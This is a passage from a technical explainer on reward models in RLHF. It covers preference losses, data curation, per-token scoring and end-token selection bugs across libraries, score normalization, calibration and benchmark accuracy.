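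*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* drops the margin term from the loss because it helped less as the dataset grew. One plausible reason is that a model trained with the basic loss on a large dataset already gets much of the same information from how often people choose one kind of response over another.

For ties, *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project in which a language model answered questions by browsing the web, used a "soft" label of 50%. The loss for a tie is then the average of the losses for the two possible choices:

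loss = −½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A)

WebGPT gave tied pairs a label of 50% in the cross-entropy loss, so the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. When the scores differ by 2, the loss pushes them together with a gradient of 0.381. For pairs that weren't tied, WebGPT ignored the strength of the preference and kept only its direction.

Other projects avoid ties. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* filters out pairs with similar responses. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no tie option, so that they would look harder for small differences. Among pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% still had a consistent winner. But dropping the undecided pairs discards the information that their responses are about equally good, which a soft label would keep.

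### Comparisons or ratings

A reward model can learn from ratings instead of comparisons. In this approach, called *regression*, the model predicts the rating of a single response, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Earlier tests of the two approaches were hard to interpret because each approach used different data. Wang and colleagues removed this problem by having annotators rate both responses to a prompt on a five-point scale and then compare them.

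They also tested a third way to use the strength of a preference, which they called the scaled loss:

loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the data. Unlike the margin, this weighting doesn't set a minimum gap. If all the labels in the 73-to-27 example had the same strength, the gap would still settle at 1.

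All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the pairwise ones trained on 6,766 pairs. Some of the pairwise models trained directly from the language model, and others continued from the finished regression model. The scores are from RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses in 2,985 tasks:

| Loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
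|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Basic pairwise | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Pairwise with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled pairwise | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best pairwise model trained directly from the language model came within 0.3 points of the regression model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Training on both ratings and comparisons worked best, and extrapolating the weight changes from the second round of training raised the score further, to 94.1. These differences are small and come from one base model and one benchmark. The margin added nothing or almost nothing here, even with a small dataset, so the size of Meta's dataset may not be the only reason the margin stopped helping there.

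The strength labels for the scaled loss can come from a language model instead of people. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Its developers had GPT-4o judge how much better the chosen response was in each of 80,000 pairs, and used those judgments as weights in the loss.

### Curating millions of pairs

More recent open projects have focused mostly on the data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after curation. They trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the curated pairs, using only the basic pairwise loss. They had compared several open reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, and every version with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original.

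Their curation had two stages. The first ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Human annotators checked a small share of them. They had to verify facts with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled the rest, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. In each round the team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. The team then searched for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about.

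The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and filtered out labels that conflicted with its predictions.

The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. INF-ORM, the best earlier open model in the comparison, averaged 73.8 with almost nine times as many parameters. An experimental version that was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6.

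In several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, Liu and colleagues found that curation mattered more than the amount of data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on their initial reward model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. In the first round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs added another 0.9.

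The annotators' working conditions mattered just as much. The score started at 71.0, and annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. With machine-written notes on the task and the qualities to look for, they raised it to 72.1, and with the full rules and tools, to 74.2. Those tools included language models, so the experiment shows the value of people working with AI more than that of people working alone. It covers only the first of the eight rounds because repeating the whole process would have taken too long.

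Smaller projects can filter their data using only a first reward model. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained one on a public dataset of human preferences, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each training pair, and kept the pairs with the widest gaps. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and a policy against it. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those that people had chosen in the dataset. For a policy based on Llama 2, the win rate was 80% with all the data and 90% with the top 60% of pairs. Two other language models improved by 5 and 11 points. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they probably overstate the gain a little.

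In theory, close pairs should be the most informative about the size of a gap. But each pair in this dataset had only one label, and GPT-4 agreed with that label less than half the time in the fifth of a sample with the narrowest gaps. When filtering left less than about 50% of the data, the policies generally got worse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the remaining pairs teaching too simple a preference.

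Instead of dropping pairs, one can learn how much each should count. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) multiply each pair's loss by its own weight, as the scaled loss does, but set the weights by their effect on the finished reward model. All the weights start at 1. After a stretch of training, they measure the reward model's loss on a small, trusted *target set*. They then calculate how slightly increasing each pair's weight would have changed that loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

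The test used 45,000 pairs with human labels and 110,000 with labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the best reward model, but with learned weights, the combination beat either source alone. The method also helped when the training data came from a different field than the test data. A reward model trained on general chat comparisons had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding pairs, barely better than the 0.693 that comes from giving every response the same score. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

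Calculating these weights takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues also trained a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings of its text. They fitted the formula using a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, and it improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, even on pairs that weren't used to fit it. The target set can be small. When they had a fixed number of science, mathematics and coding pairs, using 250 as the target set and training on the rest worked better than using all of them as the target set or training on all of them.

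## How the network computes a score at every token and selects one

A trained reward model scores a response in three steps. The transformer computes a hidden state at every position, the linear head turns each hidden state into a number, and a few lines of ordinary code select the number at the end of the response. The last step often goes wrong, and the error is easy to miss because the result still looks like a score.

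### The forward pass

Software usually scores several texts at once, as a *batch*. Suppose a batch contains two texts, the egg question followed by response A and the same question followed by response B. If the question has nine tokens (counting the hyphen as one), the first text has 9 + 13 + 1 = 23 tokens, including the EOS token, and the second has 9 + 11 + 1 = 21. All texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software adds two padding tokens to the second. It also makes an *attention mask*, which has a 1 for every real token and a 0 for every padding token.

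Each token enters the network as a *token id*, its number in the model's list of tokens. In a model whose hidden states are 4,096 numbers long, the data then change shape as follows:

| Stage | Shape | Egg example |
|---|---|---|
| Token ids | (batch, length) | (2, 23) |
| Hidden states | (batch, length, width) | (2, 23, 4096) |
| Scores | (batch, length, 1) | (2, 23, 1) |
| End scores | (batch, 1) | (2, 1) |

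The head applies the same weights w to the hidden state h at every position t:

score_t = w_1 h_(t,1) + w_2 h_(t,2) + … + w_4096 h_(t,4096)

Some versions also add a constant. The sum doesn't use the hidden states at other positions, so the end score is the same whether the software selects a position before or after applying the head. The sample code in Lambert's textbook first selects the hidden state at the last real token and then applies the head once. Other software applies the head at every position and then selects one of the results.

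Computing the per-token scores takes almost no extra computation. In a model with seven billion parameters, the head performs 4,096 multiplications at each position, while the transformer performs about 6.5 billion. The transformer has to process the earlier positions anyway, because the last position attends to them. For response A, applying the head to the 22 other positions adds about 90,000 multiplications to roughly 150 billion.

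### A worked example

*Beaver's Reward Model* is PKU-Alignment's model card, or documentation page, for a reward model with 6.6 billion parameters. The team built the model from Meta's LLaMA for Safe-RLHF, an open-source RLHF project. In the card's example, a user types "hello" and the assistant offers to help. The network returns 28 scores, from −19.75 at the first position to −11.4375 at the last.

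The software packs its results into an object called ScoreModelOutput, which has five fields:

| Field | Shape in the example | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| scores | (1, 28, 1) | The head's output at every position |
| end_scores | (1, 1) | The score at the end position, −11.4375 |
| last_hidden_state | (1, 28, 4096) | The hidden state at every position |
| end_last_hidden_state | (1, 4096) | The hidden state at the end position |
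| end_index | (1) | The end position, 27 |

The "last" in last_hidden_state refers to the last layer, not the last token. The end position is 27, not 28, because the software counts from zero. Each of the two other "end" fields is a copy of one entry in a larger field.

A reply to evanfrick in *Example Code Doesn't Work*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains a copy of the Safe-RLHF code. For each text, the code finds the last 1 in the attention mask and returns the score at that position as `end_scores`, without checking which token is there. This is the score at the EOS token if the text ends with one, or at whichever token comes last if the text breaks off mid-sentence.

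The card's example has no EOS token. Its text stops at the question mark after "today", and LLaMA's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally adds a token at the start but none at the end. The usual split gives 27 tokens plus the start token, which accounts for all 28 scores, so the −11.4375 most likely belongs to the question mark. The example shows the output format correctly, but if training put an EOS token after every response, as is standard, that number is a prefix score and not the score the complete reply would get.

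The first 13 scores, for the start token, a fixed opening phrase and the label for the user, lie between −24 and −18. At the user's "hello" the score rises by 8.8 to −12.94, the largest change in the sequence. Within the assistant's reply, the scores stay around −6 from "How" to "you", then fall to −9.19 at "today" and −11.44 at the question mark. Since the largest change comes at the user's word, a change between neighbouring scores can't simply measure how good the assistant's latest word was.

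### Scores before the EOS token

Huang and colleagues did include the EOS token when they printed the scores for the summary that begins "Been with GF". The policy that wrote it and the reward model each had one billion parameters. These are the scores near its start and end:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| Be | −4.87 |
| en | −4.47 |
| with | −5.85 |
| GF | −4.99 |
| for | −7.04 |
| 15 | −6.57 |
| … | … |
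| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| EOS token | 0.65 |

They found the same pattern for every policy and reward model they examined, with scores before the EOS token almost always negative. They treat only the score at the EOS token as valid, because their training loss used no other position. The negative sign has no special meaning, because after training they shifted the head's output so that human-written summaries averaged zero at the EOS token, and nothing set the level of the scores at earlier positions.

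The table also shows how much a small error in selection can change the score. Reading it one position early would give 0.24 instead of 0.65, and reading it two positions early would give −1.83. The scores of the team's one-billion-parameter reward models have a standard deviation of about 1.66 on the validation data, so the first error is a quarter of a standard deviation and the second is one and a half.

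### Why some software returns every position

Safe-RLHF keeps the outputs at earlier tokens as well as the end score, partly because it uses one class, a template for building networks, for three purposes. Depending on a setting, the network becomes a reward model, a *cost model*, which scores how harmful a response is, or the critic used in reinforcement learning. The critic has to make a prediction at every token.

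The critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, which is easier if both have the same structure. That is the default in PaddleNLP's *RLHF*, the guide to a toolkit whose reinforcement learning code follows Safe-RLHF.

Some training losses also need the scores at earlier positions. PaddleNLP lets the user choose between a sequence-wise loss, which is the default, and a token-wise loss. Two kinds of reward model that Lambert describes, used mostly for reasoning tasks, also need these earlier scores. An *outcome reward model* estimates at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and a *process reward model* gives a score at the end of each reasoning step.

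Developers can also look at the scores to check a model. Huang and colleagues noticed the negative values this way.

### How different libraries find the end

Libraries differ mainly in how they locate the last token of the response. DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's RLHF software, looks for the first padding token after the prompt and takes the score just before it. Huang and colleagues use nearly the same rule but search the whole text. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a class that computes a score at every position but returns only the one at the rightmost non-padding token. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's library for training reward models and policies, tells users to train their reward model with this class.

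| Software | Where it reads the end score | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | Last position with a 1 in the attention mask | All scores, end score and hidden states |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Just before the first padding token after the prompt | All scores and end score |
| Transformers and TRL | Rightmost token that isn't the padding token | End score |
| vLLM, "classify" | Last token | One result per text |
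| vLLM, "token_classify" | No selection | One result per token |

These rules select the same token when a text ends with one EOS token followed by padding tokens that differ from it. Some projects don't rely on the EOS token. XTuner, a toolkit for fine-tuning language models, appends a special reward token to the conversation and computes the loss only from the output at that token. According to Huang and colleagues, the researcher Andrej Karpathy has said OpenAI's newer systems also take the score from such a token.

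The last two rows of the table describe vLLM, a program that runs trained models on a server. vLLM's *Reward Usages* sorts reward models by the type of output required. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models belong under "classify" and give one score per text. InternLM2's reward models, the mathematics reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, and process reward models belong under "token_classify", which gives per-token results. For process reward models, vLLM can return just the outputs at the markers between steps. Since version 0.21, a running model supports only one of the two tasks. The default is "classify", according to vLLM's *Token Classification Usages*, so users who want per-token results must request them when starting the model.

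An older version of vLLM had the opposite default. Its "reward" task returned a result at every position, so a program written for it has to take the last number from a list. SGLang is another server program, and its guide *Reward models* includes Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B among models that return "a scalar reward score or classification result". An engineer who moves this model from one server to the other should therefore check whether the output is a single number or a list.

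According to vLLM's *Pooling Models*, the server also normally applies a function that turns the results of both tasks into probabilities, unless the user switches this off. If that function is logistic, response A's score of 1.2 becomes 0.77 and response B's score of −0.3 becomes 0.43. A still ranks above B, but the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.34. With the new gap, the Bradley–Terry formula would give a 58% chance that people prefer A, instead of the correct 82%.

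### Padding

Many tokenizers have no padding token, so engineers often pad with the EOS token instead. TRL does this automatically in that case. Code that identifies padding by its token id then can't distinguish the real EOS token from the padding after it. In the egg example, Transformers would skip the EOS token of response A and return the score at the final full stop.

This does no harm if training and later use have the same setting, because training then also compares the scores at the full stop. It causes an error if the reward model was trained with a separate padding token but is later run with the EOS token as padding, because the score then comes from a position that the loss never used. Safe-RLHF's rule avoids this problem as long as the attention mask is correct, because the rule doesn't use token ids. Its code therefore requires a mask to score more than one text at a time.

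The example code in zen-E's model card, *OPT-350m reward model by DeepSpeed-Chat*, uses the EOS token for padding. Each example text ends with an end-of-text marker followed by a real EOS token, so the search for padding stops at that EOS token and the code reads the score one place earlier, at the end-of-text marker. This is correct if training read the score there too. The search starts at the third token, whatever the length of the prompt, so in a conversation with an EOS token after every turn, it would stop at the first of them and ignore the rest of the conversation.

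Another reason Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token is that the language model needs to learn to end its answers. During supervised fine-tuning, the software leaves padding out of the loss, so if the EOS token doubles as padding, the software leaves out the real EOS token too. The resulting model often generates text up to the length limit, and the reward model then receives responses without an EOS token.

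The padding side also matters, because some code finds the end by counting the real tokens and subtracting one, which works only with right padding. Training software usually pads on the right, but text generation requires left padding so that the prompt's last token is next to the first new one. Response B and its prompt have 21 tokens, so the rule gives position 20. This is the EOS token with right padding, but two padding tokens on the left shift everything two places to the right, so position 20 is then the word "done".

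Lambert's sample code counts tokens this way, so it needs right padding. In early 2025, *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* replaced the Transformers library's own faulty rules. One class, for the biomedical language model BioGPT, kept the counting rule until June 2026. Ting Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* describes the effect as "silently wrong logits and loss". Because the training loss was wrong as well as the scores, anyone who trained that class with left padding fitted the head at the wrong positions.

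Padding on the left or the right makes little difference if the code selects the correct token. With right padding, a causal transformer computes the same hidden states as without padding, because the real tokens can't attend to anything after them. With left padding, the attention mask has to block the padding tokens. Huang and colleagues compared the two for their largest reward model and found an average difference of 0.0005, which is probably due to rounding.

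### Truncation and templates

Every model has a maximum input length, and software commonly cuts off the end of a longer text, including its EOS token. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model based on Mistral-7B whose tokenizer was set to add an EOS token to every text. In a batch of five texts, two had no EOS token because the software had shortened them without putting it back.

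The output doesn't show that the EOS token is missing. For example, the copied Safe-RLHF code includes a function that cuts texts to 2,048 tokens and returns the end score without checking for an EOS token. Huang and colleagues call the reward of a response without an EOS token undefined, and during reinforcement learning they replace it with a fixed low score. Someone using a reward model to rank long responses can add a similar check. The opposite mistake, two EOS tokens in a row, happens when both the template and the tokenizer add one, and should cause only small problems, according to Interconnects.

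A *chat template* is the fixed text around a conversation that marks who wrote what. The end score depends on everything before the last token, so the template has to match the one used in training. Beaver's model card and the copied code format the template differently. The code puts a space between the colon after the assistant's label and the reply, and the model card doesn't. That could change how the tokenizer splits the first word of the reply.

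Interconnects measured the effect of a wrong template on Beaver's cost model. With the correct template, chosen responses averaged 3.61 and rejected ones 3.77. With the wrong template, the averages were 2.68 and 2.77. The wrong template lowered both scores by about one point, so the model's accuracy on pairs changed by only one or two percentage points. A fixed threshold, such as blocking every response with a cost above 3, would give very different results with the two templates.

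### Batch size

A text's score shouldn't depend on the other texts in its batch. Interconnects began its investigation after a user reported that it did. The user had tested the same cost model on the same UltraFeedback preference pairs three times and got an accuracy of 0.429 with one text per batch, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three. Accuracy below 0.5 isn't surprising here, because the model scores harm and these pairs mostly reflect general quality.

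Interconnects repeated the test and made two changes, turning truncation off and padding on the left. It also tested a strong reward model and an older one from the OpenAssistant project:

| Model and set-up | Batch of 1 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model, before the changes | 0.431 | – | 0.477 | – |
| Cost model, after the changes | 0.466 | 0.479 | 0.467 | 0.465 |
| Cost model, after the changes, correct template | 0.452 | 0.460 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
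| Strong reward model | 0.764 | – | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 0.590 | – | 0.599 | 0.600 |

The first row is odd because the average scores in its two runs are almost identical. Truncation could explain this. If a long prompt fills the whole input, the software cuts off both responses, leaving two identical texts. With one text per batch, their scores are exactly equal, which counts as a mistake if the test requires the chosen response to score higher. In larger batches, tiny rounding differences break the tie, and about half of these pairs count as correct. The second row fits this explanation because accuracy with one text per batch rose to about the level of the other batch sizes once truncation was off.

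The smaller differences that remain come from rounding. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order for batches of different shapes, and each order rounds differently. Reward models usually run at reduced precision, which makes the rounding coarser. Beaver's example uses a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 in magnitude are 0.0625 apart, so the next possible score below −11.4375 is −11.5. Interconnects reports that 32-bit numbers reduce the variation but don't remove it. A gap of 0.0625 between two responses' scores corresponds to a 51.6% predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred, so rounding mainly reverses pairs with almost equal scores.

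One model family had a much larger fault. Interconnects gave a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of transformer, five copies of the same text in one batch. The scores were −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, and the software gave no warning. A model with a different architecture returned −1.1133 all five times. This test takes a few seconds and works on any reward model.

Interconnects also found that many published reward models have the wrong number of outputs. The Transformers class was designed to sort texts into categories and can return one number per category. A reward model normally needs only one, but the OpenAssistant model in the table has more. Some models deliberately have several outputs to score different qualities, so an engineer has to find out which number is the overall score.

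Accuracy varied by about one percentage point in both the strong model and the OpenAssistant model, although the average gap between chosen and rejected scores was 2.64 in the first and 0.82 in the second. These results don't show that models with a wider gap are less sensitive to noise, as Interconnects suggests they should be. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. Several of the losses that Wang and colleagues compared on RewardBench differ by less than that, so changing the batch size might change their ranking.

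## What the size of a score means

A negative score doesn't by itself show that a response is bad. Beaver's reward model returned −11.4375 for a polite offer of help, and another reward model might give the same reply a 3. Training acts only on differences between scores, so it never determines what zero means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accordingly warns that a single score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", so it can't be read as the probability that the response is correct.

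The simplest way to interpret −11.4 is to score another response to the same prompt with the same model. If the other response gets −13.4, the model predicts that people will prefer the first one 88% of the time. If it gets −9.4, the prediction is 12%.

Huang and colleagues report scores for several summaries of a Reddit post about getting over a crush. The human-written summary got −1.66, a summary from a fine-tuned model got −3.42, and one from a policy trained with reinforcement learning got 2.87. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer the policy's summary to the human one 99% of the time, and the human one to the fine-tuned model's 85% of the time. The team had set zero at the average score for human-written summaries, so the human summary's negative score means only that it fell below that average.

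### Other prompts and other models

A score of 4 for an answer about tax and a score of 1.2 for an answer about eggs aren't directly comparable, because each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary offset. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes this offset. If the reference answers score 4.5 and −0.3, the tax answer is 0.5 below its reference and the egg answer is 1.5 above. Comparing these differences assumes that the reference answers are equally good and that people judge both kinds of answer equally consistently, since disagreement between people shrinks the gaps between scores.

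Scores from different models are even harder to compare. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model four times with different random seeds. The average score was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 2.39 between runs. The spread of scores within a run was much more stable, averaging 1.36 with a standard deviation of 0.21 between runs. The team probably calculated the average scores before setting the zero point, a step that would have removed most of the variation in them.

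Rescaling two reward models' scores to the same average and spread doesn't make the scores match. *PoEM* (2026) reports how well other reward models' scores explain the variance in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model's scores for responses to the same prompt. The best of five smaller models trained on the same preference data explained 84% of the variance. The best of nine models from other groups explained 43%, and a weighted combination of all nine explained 55%.

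### Setting zero and scale

Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by subtracting the average score of the human-written summaries:

r′ = r − (1/N) Σ r(prompt_i, reference_i)

Huang and colleagues did the same and stored the correction as a constant in the output layer. Their largest model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so −11.4 would be a very bad score on this scale, six standard deviations below the average human-written summary.

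The Safe-RLHF code posted in reply to evanfrick can adjust both the zero point and the scale. It uses the mean μ and standard deviation s of the end scores it has seen in training:

| Option | Formula | Network that uses it by default |
|---|---|---|
| affine | (r − μ) / (s + 10⁻⁸) | Reward model |
| scale | r / (s + 10⁻⁸) | Cost model |
| translate | r − μ | None |
| identity | r | Critic |

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. "Scale" never changes a score's sign, which is useful for a cost model if zero separates harmless from harmful responses.

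The code can update μ in two ways. If it has seen n scores and a new batch has k scores with mean b, the running mean becomes

μ_new = μ + (b − μ) × k / (n + k)

The alternative is an exponential moving average, μ_new = 0.9μ + 0.1b, which gives recent batches more weight. If 9,900 scores averaged −10 and the next 100 average −12, the running mean moves to −10.02 and the moving average to −10.2. The running variance combines the old and new variances and adds a term for the difference between the two means:

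v_new = [n v + k v_b + (b − μ)² × n k / (n + k)] / (n + k)

Here v is the old variance and v_b is the batch variance. The moving-average version updates the variance with the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights as the mean.

Normalization is off by default, so a Safe-RLHF model normally returns raw scores. If its developers chose one of the two updating methods, the model's configuration file contains the mean and variance, and a user can check how far a score of −11.4 is from the mean. When normalization is on, the code also normalizes the prefix scores with the end scores' mean and standard deviation, so the prefix scores may not average zero.

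Hugging Face's TRL library can instead centre the scores during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

With the recommended λ of 0.01, scores of 7 and 6 incur a penalty of 1.69, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 incur none, although both pairs differ by 1. The penalty pushes both scores in a pair in the same direction by the same amount, so it affects the gap between them only indirectly, through the network's shared parameters. It also pushes each pair's average towards zero separately, so two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another will both tend to average zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't indicate the same quality on every prompt.

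Subtracting a constant from all of a trained reward model's scores doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty. The constant does matter if the training software gives some responses a fixed score instead. For example, Huang and colleagues give −1 to any response without an EOS token. This is a mild penalty when human-written summaries average zero, but if responses with an EOS token averaged −11, it would be a large reward for never stopping.

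Dividing the scores by s changes the policy unless the engineer also divides the KL penalty's coefficient, β, by s. Maximizing r/s minus β times the KL divergence leads to the same policy as maximizing r minus sβ times the divergence, so dividing the scores by 2 doubles the penalty's effective strength. Some reinforcement learning software rescales the rewards again in each batch.

The choice also matters if scores are normalized while the reward model is training. Subtracting μ has no effect on the pairwise loss because it cancels out, but dividing by s does change the loss. Because s tracks the spread of the scores, scaling up all the scores doesn't push the predicted preference probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

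### Calibration

A score gap of 2 means the model predicts an 88% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response. The model is *calibrated* if people choose that response in about 88% of such pairs and the predictions at other gaps are equally accurate. To check, engineers group new preference pairs by their score gap Δ, plot how often people chose the higher-scoring response in each group, and compare the points with the predicted curve, σ(Δ). The model is overconfident where the points fall below the curve and underconfident where they fall above it.

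*RewardUQ* (2026) defines an *expected calibration error* for reward models, which summarizes the plot in one number. Pairs are grouped into bins by predicted probability, and the error is the average distance between prediction and outcome across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the pairs. If half the pairs have a prediction of 60% and an outcome of 58%, and the other half have a prediction of 90% and an outcome of 80%, the error is 6 percentage points.

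In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

The test pairs came from the same kind of data as the training pairs, and the predictions were less reliable on other data. When the team kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Even a calibrated model would show some of this drop, because two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. But good responses are also harder to tell apart and rarer in the training data. On some human-written test pairs, the models gave the worse response a much higher score. In the worst case, a subtly false account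 of US elections scored far above an honest "I don't know".

In the later summarization work, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the score gap but that their models were still poorly calibrated. They suggest that the greater variety of the validation set caused the poor calibration.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models' calibration on benchmarks correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives a calibration error of 26.7% for a general 32-billion-parameter language model and 5.2% for the best reward model trained by its method. The reward model was also more accurate (90.9% against 69.6%). It predicts probabilities for quality grades, and the test covered three grades (bad, normal and good), so these figures don't show how well a Bradley–Terry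 score gap predicts people's choices.

Benchmarks with a single right answer also make calibration harder to interpret. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer response A, and the benchmark records only that A is better. A reward model that predicts 73% matches their preferences exactly, but over many such pairs its choice would agree with the benchmark every time, so it would look under-confident.

If the gaps between a model's scores are consistently too wide or too narrow, engineers can divide them by a constant T, fitted on new pairs, and use σ(Δ/T) as the prediction. This doesn't change any ranking. To turn a single score into a probability, they need a different kind of data, such as responses that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. They can fit σ(a × r + b) to those labels. With a = 0.5 and b = 6, for example, a score of −11.4 means a 57% chance that the response is acceptable.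 The result is reliable only for prompts like those in the labelled data, because the level of the scores varies between prompts.

### How benchmarks measure accuracy

Most tests of reward models measure accuracy, regardless of the size of the scores. They often use preference pairs, where guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by giving the reward model one correct response and three wrong ones. The correct response must score highest, and guessing gives 25%. A model that scored the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on 73% of prompts.

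The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions from real users. They cover six areas: factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u") and ties. The ties questions have several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". In this area, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as the order. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong answer should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. If "red" scores 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0, the order is correct, but the gap of 1 between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the gap of 2 between "red" and "green".

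Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest average in Malik and colleagues' results is 84.1, for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0 for a system in which a language model consults scoring guides and runs checks before it gives a verdict:

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
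|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM, with extra material for each prompt | 86.0 | 91.5 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 |

Skill-RM's method adds about four points to the RewardBench 2 score of Qwen3.5-27B, the model it is built on. RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style, has less room for improvement. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a score of 96.0 for a version of the Skywork model trained on a larger set of preference pairs.

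Averages hide large differences between skills. In Malik and colleagues' results, the Skywork model scored 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on precise instructions. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge that uses learned scoring guides scored 81.9 on precise instructions but 72.4 on safety, where Skywork scored 96.7.

### Does accuracy lead to a better policy?

Higher benchmark accuracy does help in *best-of-N* sampling, where the reward model only has to pick the best of N responses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with 16 responses per prompt, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The link can be looser for particular tasks. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares two image-and-text reward models that had almost equal benchmark accuracy (0.597 and 0.603) but different strengths, both as judges and in best-of-N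 sampling.

Malik and colleagues found a much weaker link in reinforcement learning. They trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly produced similar policies, about as good as one trained by direct preference optimization, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they were built on a different language model from the policy. They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

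Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how an accurate reward model can teach slowly. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the push on each response is

push = probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the policy gives responses A and B equal probability, and they score 1.2 and −0.3. The average score is 0.45, so the gradient of the expected score with respect to A's logit is 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.45) = 0.375. If the gap between the scores were 0.015 instead of 1.5, the gradient would be 0.00375. The ranking would be just as accurate, but learning would start a hundred times more slowly.

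*Reward variance* is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the average variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good response far above the rest.

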